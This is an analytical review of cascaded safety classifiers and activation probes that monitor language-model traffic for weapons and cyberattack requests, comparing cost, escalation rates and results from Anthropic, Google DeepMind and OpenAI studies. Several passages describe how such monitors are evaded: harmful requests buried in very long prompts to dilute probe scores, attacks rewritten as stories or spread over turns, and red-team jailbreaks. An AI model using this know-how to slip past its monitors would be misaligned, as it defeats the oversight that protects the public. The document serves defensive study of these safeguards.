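In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) looked for the best cascades built from eight language models at 500 budgets. The tests covered general knowledge (MMLU, TriviaQA and SimpleQA), mathematics (MATH) and programming (LiveCodeBench), but not moderation. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same cost. Allowing three, four or five models brought no further improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and at most 0.43 points in the rest.

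Overfitting is part of the reason, because a third model adds another threshold to tune. The search often picked three-model cascades that scored better on the tuning data but no better on new questions. But even when Bouchard tuned and tested on the same questions, the third model added at most half a point at nearly every budget on four of the five benchmarks.

The other reason is that hard questions tend to be hard for every model. Bouchard replaced the real confidence scores with simulated ones that detected the current model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.9, compared with 0.63 to 0.80 for the cheaper model's real scores. With the simulated scores, a third model added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. The gains vanished when the simulated scores also reflected how hard each question was for the other models, even at the same AUROC, because the cascade then escalated many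 questions that the later models also got wrong.

Cases that are hard for one guard model are probably also hard for others, but the price differences between stages can be much larger in safety cascades. In the first section's worked example, the two stages cost 1 and 50 units and 5% of exchanges are escalated, so the cascade averages 3.5 units per exchange. If the operator adds a middle stage that costs 5 units and clears half of the escalated exchanges, the average falls to 1 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.025 × 50 = 2.5 units.

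That is 29% less than the two-stage cascade costs, but the saving relative to running the last stage on everything rises only from 93% to 95%. If the middle stage wrongly clears 2% of the 950 harmful exchanges that reach it, 19 never reach the last stage, which would have caught about 17 of them. An extra stage is easier to justify when the last one is extremely expensive. It also has to classify well, and the three-stage pipeline in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* did worse on familiar data than its last stage alone.

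### Why benchmark savings don't carry over to live traffic

An escalation rate is an average over harmful and harmless cases. If $\pi$ is the base rate, and $e_h$ and $e_s$ are the shares of harmful and harmless cases that the gate escalates, then

$$e = \pi e_h + (1-\pi)e_s$$

Both shares count equally toward the escalation rate on a benchmark where half the cases are harmful, but on traffic where one exchange in a thousand is harmful, the rate is almost exactly $e_s$.

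A cascade with a one-sided gate saves more on live traffic than on a balanced benchmark, because harmful exchanges are much rarer in live traffic. The first stage in the worked example escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and 4.9% of harmless ones. On a balanced benchmark it would escalate 50% of cases, and the cascade would cost 48% less than its second stage alone. On live traffic, with the same classifier and threshold, it escalates 5% of cases, and the cascade costs 93% less.

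With a two-sided gate, the change can go in either direction, because the gate escalates low-confidence cases, which may be mostly harmless or mostly harmful. *GLiNER Guard* reports an average escalation rate of 43% for prompts, but if half of all the prompts were harmful, the rate for harmless prompts could be anything from 0% to 86%.

*StepShield* (2026) reports a cascade for monitoring individual steps of AI agents whose savings hardly depended on the base rate. Fixed text patterns, which cost practically nothing, check each step first, and steps with a confidence between 0.40 and 0.80 go to a language model at $0.0003 each. The cascade escalated 25.8% of steps, saving 74.2% of the cost of sending everything to the language model. When the share of rogue steps rose from 1% to 20%, the escalation rate rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%. By the formula above, the cascade escalated about 25% of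 ordinary steps and 34% of rogue ones. The saving is stable because about a quarter of ordinary steps fall in the escalation range, however rare rogue steps are.

The formula assumes that harmless cases look the same in the benchmark and in live traffic, which is often untrue. Benchmarks often include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as Chen's legal questions, and a gate will escalate these more often than everyday requests. The first stage in *PGuard* (2026) flagged only 0.215% of responses to ordinary instructions from the ALPACA dataset. At that rate, the second stage could cost 465 times as much per case as the first before it made up half of the bill, so the operator could afford a very good one, and nearly all further savings would have to come from the first stage. Live traffic can also be harder than a benchmark, for example if users paste in long documents or write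 in languages that the first stage handles badly.

Operators can estimate how many cases the first stage would escalate by running it on a sample of their own traffic.

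## What changes when the first stage reads the main model's activations?

Cascades of separate guard models often save less time and compute than expected, because the first stage uses some of both. A probe on the main model's activations uses almost none. In *GLiNER Guard*, the cascade that escalated 62% of prompts took about as long as running the second stage on all of them. If the first stage had taken no time, the cascade would have taken 38% less time.

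### From activations to a score

At each of its layers, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the list has 8,192 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$s_t = w^\top h_t + b$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation vector for token $t$, and $w$ and $b$ are the learned weights and offset. A sigmoid function then converts the score to a probability. Developers usually fit $w$ and $b$ by logistic regression on labelled prompts, without changing the main model.

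*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) estimates that its main probe uses about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitor with 8 billion parameters uses about 16 billion, a million times as many. The comparison excludes the operations needed to produce the activations, which the main model computes anyway.

A probe gets the main model's activations without extra computation only if it uses the text exactly as the model processes it. Asking the same 70-billion-parameter model in a separate prompt whether a conversation is risky takes a second full pass. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tried a compromise. They added a question about harm to the end of the user's prompt and probed only the last token, which they estimate takes about 3% of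 the main model's compute. Any probe needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through an ordinary API can't use one.

### Pooling the token scores

A probe gives one score per token, but the gate needs one score per prompt. The simplest fix is to average the token scores. Because the probe is linear, this gives the same result as scoring the average activation vector, so developers can train on one vector per prompt and still apply the weights to single tokens later. However, averaging dilutes short harmful requests. A 20-token request contributes only 1% of the average in a 2,000-token prompt.

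Taking the highest token score avoids dilution but causes false positives on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, the chance of a false positive is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000.

Cunningham and colleagues use a moving average as a compromise. At each token, the running value is half the new score plus half the previous value, and the prompt's score is the highest value reached. An isolated spike therefore counts for less than a short run of suspicious text. If one token scores 1 and all others score 0, the prompt scores 0.5, but if three consecutive tokens score 1, it scores 0.875.

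An attention probe learns which tokens should count most. It has two weight vectors, $q$ for how much a token matters and $v$ for how harmful it looks, and computes a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t e^{q^\top h_t}\, v^\top h_t}{\sum_t e^{q^\top h_t}}$$

Each new token changes all the weights, but Kramár and colleagues show that the probe can update its score without recomputing the whole sum. It only needs to store the current average and the logarithm of the denominator, not any earlier activations.

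### Two cascades from 2025

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. This category is broader than misuse because it includes requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the test data came from six existing datasets. Attention pooling and plain averaging did better than taking the maximum, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. No input was longer than about 4,000 tokens.

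At a false positive rate of 1%, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. They conclude that the probe isn't good enough to act on its own, but could work as a first stage with a false positive rate of 20% to 40%. On mostly low-stakes traffic, a one-sided gate with that false positive rate would escalate roughly 20% to 40% of all cases. It would save 60% to 80% of the second stage's compute, well short of the millionfold difference in compute between the two monitors.

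For their own cascade, they ranked all cases by probe score, escalated those closest to the median, and averaged the two stages' scores for each escalated case. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the second stage, escalating 40% of cases worked as well as running that model on every case. A fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter second stage also improved the results, even though it did worse than the probe on its own. Some of that gain comes from averaging two different classifiers, so a gate that accepts the second stage's verdict wouldn't get it. No cascade beat the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B, though some came close using a fraction of the compute.

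McKenzie and colleagues centred the escalation band on the median score because the probe was poorly calibrated, which made a band around 0.5 unreliable. But the median is a sensible centre only because half of their test cases were high-stakes. If 5% of live traffic were high-stakes, a gate that escalated the middle tenth of scores would select almost entirely low-stakes conversations, and the highest-scoring conversations would never reach the second stage. An operator would need to move the band up to the scores where the decision is in doubt.

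Cunningham and colleagues used models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family to study prompts seeking help with biological weapons. They trained the classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 disguised versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions and 2,500 attacks that people had written against other classifiers. They compared the classifiers by recall averaged over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

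The moving-average probe performed better than a separate classifier that used about 2% as much compute as the main model, but worse than one that used about 9%. A probe that used the plain average did worse than even the smallest separate classifier. The researchers also retrained a copy of the main model's last layer, which takes the previous layer's activations as input. This worked about as well as a separate classifier that used 25% as much compute as the main model.

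They then used each classifier as the first stage of a one-sided gate, with a fine-tuned copy of the main model as the second stage. The best first stages cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. Their cost figures are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the real ones secret, but they show why the very cheapest first stage can be the best choice:

| First stage | Its cost, as a share of the second stage's | Harmless cases it can escalate on a 10% budget | On a 5% budget |
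|---|---|---|---|
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | 9.9% | 4.9% |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% | 5.75% | 0.75% |

The retrained layer classifies better than the probe, but running it uses most of a 5% budget. With the same budget, the probe can escalate more than six times as many cases, and it was the better first stage in the tests at smaller budgets.

None of the attackers in this study had targeted the probes or the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a slightly weaker first stage could give an attacker a large advantage, and they call for testing against people who know the defence. Anthropic later did such testing on the production system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

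### A cascade inside the probe

*Beyond Linear Probes* puts the cascade inside a single probe. A linear probe weighs each number in the activation vector separately, so it can't detect that two of them matter only in combination. The paper adds terms that can:

$$P(z) = w_0 + z^\top w_1 + \sum_{k=2}^{5}\sum_{r=1}^{64} \lambda_{k,r}\,(z^\top u_{k,r})^k$$

The vector $z$ is the average activation over the prompt, and the first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. The researchers train the terms in order and freeze each one before adding the next, so the probe gives a usable score wherever it stops. To score a prompt, the probe starts with the linear part and keeps adding terms, up to the fifth, while the estimated probability stays between $\tau$ and $1-\tau$.

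On WildGuardMix, the full polynomial's F1 score was 0.04 to 1.35 percentage points higher than a linear probe's, depending on the language model. On Google's Gemma 3 27B, stopping early often gave about the same F1 as evaluating every term, while using only slightly more parameters per prompt on average than a linear probe.

The compute saved is tiny, however. The full polynomial has about 257 times as many parameters as the linear probe, but for Gemma that is only 1.4 million. Since it runs once per prompt, on the average activation, it takes about 3 million operations, while Gemma needs about 50 billion for every token. An operator could evaluate every term on every prompt and save the gate for a second stage that needs far more compute, such as the language model that the paper suggests adding at the end.

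### Google DeepMind's test on cyberattack prompts

In the most detailed published test of a cascade with a probe, Kramár and colleagues tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is difficult because harmful requests resemble legitimate security work, and security work resembles ordinary programming.

The training set had 3,175 prompts, almost all short. The test data deliberately differed from it. For example, the ordinary test prompts were all about code, unlike the ordinary prompts used to set the thresholds. The test also included prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, attacks that unfold over several turns, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

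The study compared many kinds of probe, training each kind 100 times from different random starting points and keeping the version that did best on validation data. The probe the researchers chose for the cascade passes each activation vector through a small neural network, then pools the results in a way suited to long prompts. They also prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro to classify the same prompts. The table shows how often each classifier was wrong.

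| Test set | Linear probe, averaged | Attention probe | Selected probe | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary, very long | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Security questions, short | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Security questions, several turns | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
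| *Attacks missed* | | | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Very long | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
| **Weighted test error** | **6.18%** | **3.53%** | **2.64%** | **2.04%** | **2.21%** |

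The last row weights false positives on ordinary traffic by 50, misses by 5, and false positives on harmless security questions by 2, as described earlier. Applying these weights directly to the rates in the table gives about 3.1% for Flash, 4.1% for Pro and 4.2% for the selected probe, so the paper must have averaged the errors in some other way. Flash has the lowest weighted error in both calculations.

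One probe, a variant of the selected one, has a test error of 2.50%, which is worse than both Flash and Pro, although the paper describes it as outperforming all the language models. It is safer to conclude that the best probes come close to the larger Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They beat Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model with an error of 3.71%.

The ranking also depends on how heavily misses are weighted. When Kramár and colleagues gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5, the selected probe had the lowest error, at 0.88%, against 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. An operator can raise a probe's threshold when false positives matter more, while the prompted models gave only a yes or no. But at its higher threshold, the probe missed 70% of the attacks rewritten as stories.

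The cascade puts the selected probe in front of Flash, with a two-sided gate. Escalating about 8% of cases gave the lowest error, below that of either the probe or Flash alone, at roughly one fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every case. Escalating more cases raised the error again. Flash was also a better second stage than Pro at every level of cost, even though the researchers counted Pro's reasoning tokens as free.

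### How a cascade can beat its second stage

The Gemini cascade can beat Flash only if the probe does better than Flash on the cases it doesn't escalate. The table suggests that this happens with known jailbreaks, of which the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. When the probe gives a jailbreak a very high score, blocking it immediately can prevent a miss by Flash. Flash was much better at attacks spread over several turns or told as stories, so the cascade should gain from escalating those. When the escalation rate goes above its best value, Flash starts to overrule the probe on cases the probe was getting right, and the error rises back towards Flash's 2.04%.

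Cunningham and colleagues saw the same effect with a one-sided gate, where the first stage can't block anything. They attribute this to the two classifiers making different mistakes, so that the first stage filters out many harmless prompts that the second would have flagged, but few harmful ones that the second would have caught.

For example, Flash alone flags 0.3% of short ordinary prompts and misses 8.6% of short attacks. Suppose a one-sided gate passes 95% of ordinary prompts and 1% of attacks without escalating them. If the two stages err independently, the false positive rate falls to 0.015% and the miss rate rises to 9.5%. With a weight of 50 on false positives and 5 on misses, the drop in false positives outweighs the rise in misses by about three to one. With equal weights, the cascade would be worse than Flash alone.

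The gain also shrinks if both stages flag the same harmless prompts. In this example, if the gate clears only 30% of the ordinary prompts that Flash would wrongly flag, instead of 95%, the cascade does no better than Flash.

### How certain is the Gemini result?

Kramár and colleagues say that most points on their cost curves have overlapping error bars, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. The bars also measure different kinds of uncertainty. A probe's bar shows how much the result might change if the researchers trained another 100 versions and picked the best, while Flash's bar reflects the limited number of test prompts.

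The cascade's error bar combines the probe's and Flash's using a formula that treats the cascade's error as a weighted average of theirs. This would be right if the gate escalated cases at random. But a weighted average can never be lower than both of its parts, so the formula leaves out the possibility that the cascade has lower error than either classifier alone, which is what makes it interesting. A better check would be to resample the test prompts many times and count how often the cascade beats Flash on the same prompts.

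The researchers may also have chosen the best gate using test data. The paper first says that they set the gate on validation data, but later says that the plotted results come from sweeping thresholds on the test data. They consider this acceptable because they varied only one parameter. The lowest point on a noisy curve is usually slightly lower than the value the same threshold would give on new data. This bias is probably small, but the cascade's lead over Flash may be small too.

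The cost figures are hard to reconcile. If all prompts cost the same, escalating 8% of them would cost at least 8% of running Flash on everything, not 2%. According to an appendix, the best cascade escalates about 3%, which is closer but still too high. The escalated prompts may have been shorter than average, which would make a large difference in a test that includes prompts of nearly a million tokens.

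The escalation rate would also change on live traffic, because more than a third of the test prompts were attacks and many of the rest were about programming or security. Kramár and colleagues say that the study informed the probes that now run in Gemini, but they don't say whether those probes escalate to a second model.

### Attacks hidden in very long prompts

To make the long attacks, the researchers put a harmful request before, after or between large collections of code. At the thresholds chosen on short prompts, the averaging probe missed 99.1% of these attacks and the standard attention probe missed 87.9%. With either probe as the first stage, most of these attacks could pass without being escalated to Flash, which would catch 94% of them.

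Averaging fails because a harmful 20-token request makes up about 0.002% of a 900,000-token prompt. Attention pooling can in theory ignore the surrounding code, but its weights must sum to one over the whole prompt. For the 20 harmful tokens to get half of the weight, each needs about 45,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a 200-token prompt, each needs only nine times the weight. Training on short prompts does little to push a probe toward such extreme weights.

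The standard attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts, although the paper says that this kind of pooling "overtriggers" when prompts are long. The probe instead missed attacks, which fits the paper's other explanation, that the signal becomes diluted.

The researchers tried several kinds of pooling that prevent dilution. One, which they call MultiMax, has several attention heads, each with its own weights. It takes the highest-scoring token for each head and adds up those scores. The selected probe instead computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result:

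$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight of token $j$ and $v_j$ is its harm score. The weights only have to sum to one within a window, so text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute a harmful passage.

They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it tested about 2,500 probe designs and independently arrived at pooling similar to MultiMax.

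| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.93% |
| MultiMax throughout | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
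| AlphaEvolve's design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |

Most of these designs fixed the misses, but several did so by flagging far more harmless prompts. The selected probe and AlphaEvolve's design avoided both problems. However, the selected probe's 3.0% miss rate on long attacks is imprecise because it probably represents only seven missed prompts. Nearly all the reported miss rates on these attacks match a whole number of misses out of 231. AlphaEvolve also had an advantage, because the score it optimised included results on long prompts, even though its probes trained only on short ones.

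The probe trained directly on long prompts had the lowest error of any probe, but training it was 22 times as expensive. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of Google's AI chips, so the system has to keep moving them in and out.

In a cascade, false positives on long prompts also drive up the cost. Suppose that 1% of harmless prompts have 900,000 tokens, the rest have 1,000, and the second stage's cost is proportional to length. The long prompts then account for 90% of the cost of running the second stage on everything. If a one-sided gate escalates 1% of short prompts and 44% of long ones, that is only 1.4% of all prompts, but the cascade costs about 40% as much as running the second stage on everything. If the gate instead escalates 1.2% of the long prompts, the cost falls to about 1.2%.

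## How do AI developers run cascades on live traffic?

Anthropic and OpenAI both run cascades on live traffic, but Anthropic has published more figures. Its classifiers look for conversations in which someone seeks help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, describes two cascades that Anthropic built for this. The second uses a probe as its first stage.

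Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. Some harmful responses look harmless without the prompt, so Anthropic replaced both with one "exchange classifier", which evaluates each response together with the conversation that led to it. The exchange classifier seemed harder to get around but needed 50% more compute, so Anthropic adopted cascades to reduce the compute needed.

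### A first stage at a third of the price

In the first cascade, the second stage was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. The first stage was an internal model about a third of the size and cost. Anthropic's researchers set the second stage's threshold so that, running alone, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests. At that threshold, the first stage escalated about 10% of live traffic.

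If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the first stage costs about 0.33 units, and escalating a tenth of exchanges adds 0.10. The first stage's share of the bill is then

$$\frac{0.33}{0.33 + 0.10} \approx 77\%$$

which is the share that the researchers report. Most of the money was therefore going to the cheap classifier. Halving the escalation rate would have saved only about 12% of the total, so any large saving had to come from a cheaper first stage.

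This cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but more than half of that improvement came from the newer second-stage model, which would have cut compute threefold even if it had checked every exchange. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. The per-unit compute figures above imply a factor of 2.3, but rounding in the published figures could explain the difference.

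### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

The production version guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized model. Its first stage is a linear probe on Sonnet's activations, which takes almost no extra compute, and its second stage is again a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5. The probe scores each token while Sonnet is writing, and the system keeps a moving average of the scores. If the average rises above a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to Haiku.

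Anthropic tested this system in a shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores live traffic without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

The probe can allow an exchange by itself but can't block one. The second stage flagged about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe escalated, so if Anthropic had refused everything the probe escalated, it would have refused about 110 times as much traffic. The probe also escalated harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers flagged them, but in this cascade those errors only lead to some extra second-stage checks.

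Scoring unfinished answers complicates the training, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for the shared paragraph towards 50%, since half of the exchanges that contain it have the label "harmful". The researchers avoid this by giving each position in the text a weight in the training loss:

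$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the probe's logit at position $t$, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and $\tau$ is a constant they set to 1. A position with an average logit of −4 gets about one three-thousandth of the weight of a position with +4. The probe can therefore score the opening paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it gives a high score once the exchange turns harmful. In a harmless exchange, any confident alarm gets most of the weight, so the probe incurs a large penalty. This weighting suits a gate that a single alarm can trigger.

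The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get around earlier classifiers. Averaging and weighting each lowered the share of attacks that succeeded, and together they worked best. The final probe, which reads every layer of the main model, let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. It did better than the first cascade's first stage and almost as well as the fine-tuned Haiku 4.5. The test counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, although the text before the flag might already have helped the attacker. The researchers acknowledge that the test may therefore underestimate the success rate.

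### Combining both stages' scores

In most of the cascades described so far, the second stage's verdict replaces the first stage's. Anthropic's production system instead adds the two logits with fixed weights:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe's score thus affects how confident the classifier must be for the system to block. If we assume for illustration that the system blocks whenever the final logit is above 0, the required confidence changes as follows.

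| Probe's logit | Block if the classifier's probability of harm is above |
|---|---|
| −2 | 92% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.7% |

A very high probe score therefore works a little like the upper threshold of a two-sided gate, except that the classifier can still clear the exchange if it is confident enough. The system can also block an exchange that the classifier alone would have allowed, so blocking no longer requires both stages to flag the exchange.

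Adding logits has a justification in probability theory. If two classifiers are calibrated and make independent errors on harmful cases and on harmless ones, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of harm as

$$z_1 + z_2 - \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate. The last term is the same for every case, so ranking cases by the sum of the logits, or by their average, is the best possible ranking. If the second classifier always makes the same errors as the first, however, adding its logit counts the same evidence twice and contributes nothing.

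Averaging the two classifiers' outputs helps more when their errors are less correlated. If the errors are equally large and have correlation $\rho$, averaging multiplies the typical error by $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$. This reduces the error by only 2.5% when $\rho = 0.9$, but by 13% when $\rho = 0.5$.

Anthropic's data fit this explanation. On the attack exchanges, the probe's scores and Haiku's were less correlated than the scores of the two separate classifiers from the first cascade. Combining the probe with Haiku also stopped many more attacks than either did alone, while combining the two separate classifiers brought only a modest gain. All of these classifiers had similar training data, so the difference is probably that the probe uses the main model's activations as input, while the others use the text. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison on the test set itself, which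 makes the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and Haiku.

Keeping the probe's score also reduces a problem from the Gemini study, where the second stage sometimes replaced a correct classification from the probe with a wrong one. When the two scores are combined, a low-confidence second-stage result can't override a high-confidence result from the probe.

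### From a 100-fold saving to an 8-fold one

On the fixed set of attack exchanges, a cascade of the probe and Haiku was more robust than Haiku alone and used 100 times less compute. In production, the compute saving was only about eightfold. A smaller part of the gap comes from the figures' different baselines. The 100-fold figure compares the cascade with running Haiku on everything, and the 8-fold figure compares it with the first cascade, which already used fairly little compute.

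If running Haiku on every exchange takes 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first cascade takes 0.43 units. The production cascade takes about 0.055, because the probe uses almost no compute and Haiku runs on 5.5% of traffic. That is 7.9 times less than the first cascade, in line with the published figure, and 18 times less than Haiku alone.

The saving measured against Haiku alone therefore fell from 100-fold to 18-fold. This drop is the larger part of the gap, and it comes from the escalation rate. A 100-fold saving means escalating about 1% of cases, and the production system escalates more than five times as many. A lower threshold is a sensible precaution on live traffic because real attackers can adapt to the probe, whereas the fixed attacks came from people working against older classifiers.

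Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to compute if it ran on traffic to Claude Opus 4, a larger model than Sonnet 4.5. The original classifiers added 23.7%. The same second stage would add a larger percentage if it protected a model that takes less compute to run.

### Are the newer systems really harder to break?

Anthropic paid outside testers to look for attacks on each system (red-teaming). The testers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

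| System | Model it guarded | Compute (earlier system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
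| Production cascade | Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The compute savings are far too large to be measurement noise. The security figures are much weaker evidence because they rest on so few vulnerabilities. If the production cascade were no better than the first cascade, testers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about 48% of the time. Even if it were as weak as the earlier system, they would find one or none about 12% of the time.

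Pooling the three newer systems gives somewhat stronger evidence, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier system. If all four systems were equally secure, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Reading the whole exchange therefore probably helped. The data can't show whether the production cascade is more secure than the first cascade, or whether either is more secure than the exchange classifier alone.

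These calculations treat every query as an independent attempt, but testers send many queries while refining one idea. The query count also depends on the classifier, because the researchers included only testers with more than 5% of their queries refused. A stricter classifier would add more testers to the count and so lower the rate.

The tests also changed. The guarded model was different, but the researchers don't think this matters much, since earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For the two cascades, they also replaced four of the eight questions, gave the testers sample questions with marking criteria, and paid more for attacks that worked on every question. The extra help and money should have made the cascades look worse, but the new questions could have made them look better or worse.

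No tester in the paid programme got either cascade to answer all eight questions in half the detail of an unguarded model, despite about 1,700 hours of work on the production version. But experts outside the programme found attacks that did this to the first cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort, so the testers' failure does not show that no such attack exists.

The production cascade refuses more live traffic than the first cascade, 0.050% compared with 0.036%, or about 140 more refusals per million exchanges. Anthropic's announcement compares the 0.050% with the 0.38% of its original classifiers, an 87% drop. Compared with the version of the earlier system in the table, the drop is 32%. These rates are shares of all traffic and include correct refusals, so they are not false positive rates. For example, if one exchange in ten thousand were harmful and the production cascade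 caught them all, a fifth of its refusals would be correct.

### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a cascade that covers two areas, cybersecurity and biological or chemical weapons. Two tiers scan all conversations. The first is a fast classifier that decides whether the content is about one of these areas, but not whether it is harmful.

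For the more capable GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, the first tier consists of several topic classifiers. Some read the main model's activations, and others are updated versions of classifiers OpenAI used for earlier models. A flag from any one of them triggers escalation. This catches content that a single classifier would miss, but it also escalates every classifier's false positives. If one classifier flags 4% of traffic and another flags 3%, the first tier escalates between 4% and 7%, depending on how much the flagged traffic overlaps.

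The second tier is a language model that reasons about the content before judging it. It decides which category, if any, in OpenAI's list of threats a response belongs to, and blocks the response if that category is high-risk. OpenAI compares it to gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model it released for the same kind of work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that the internal tool behind that model lets OpenAI change a safety policy faster than it could retrain a classifier, but uses more compute and time. Na expected reasoning to help guard models with this kind of task, in which they sort content by a detailed list of threats.

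For riskier uses, Sol and Terra also have a separate set of activation classifiers that monitor for signs that the model is about to produce something harmful. When one of them fires, the system pauses the answer while another check examines the content. If the check confirms the harm, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise, the text resumes. Only users whose conversations trigger a classifier have to wait.

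OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two tiers and the same pause for Astra, the more powerful model that OpenAI released in September.

### Recall without an escalation rate

OpenAI measured the combined recall of both tiers for GPT-5.6. The test cases included borderline conversations from live traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples.

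| Area | Overall | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 94.8% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 80.6% | 74.9% | 79.8% |

"Overall" presumably counts a case as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the response. If so, checking prompts adds about five percentage points to recall in biology but less than one in cybersecurity, because the prompt check also missed nearly all the cyberattack cases that the response check missed. If the two checks had missed cases independently, overall recall in cybersecurity would have been about 95%.

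The table doesn't show which tier is responsible for the misses. The system catches a case only if the first tier escalates it and the second then flags it, so each tier must catch at least 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. The topic classifiers may have failed to classify the remaining fifth as cybersecurity, or the reasoning monitor may have checked it and allowed it. Developers would fix the first problem with a better topic classifier and the second with a better monitor or a clearer policy.

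OpenAI's descriptions of these monitors give no escalation rate, false positive rate or cost. Outsiders would need the escalation rate to estimate how much the first tier saves, and the false positive rate to judge how good the recall is. OpenAI reports that the cybersecurity safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and acknowledges that they can inconvenience harmless users. It doesn't say how much of the extra blocked activity was harmful.

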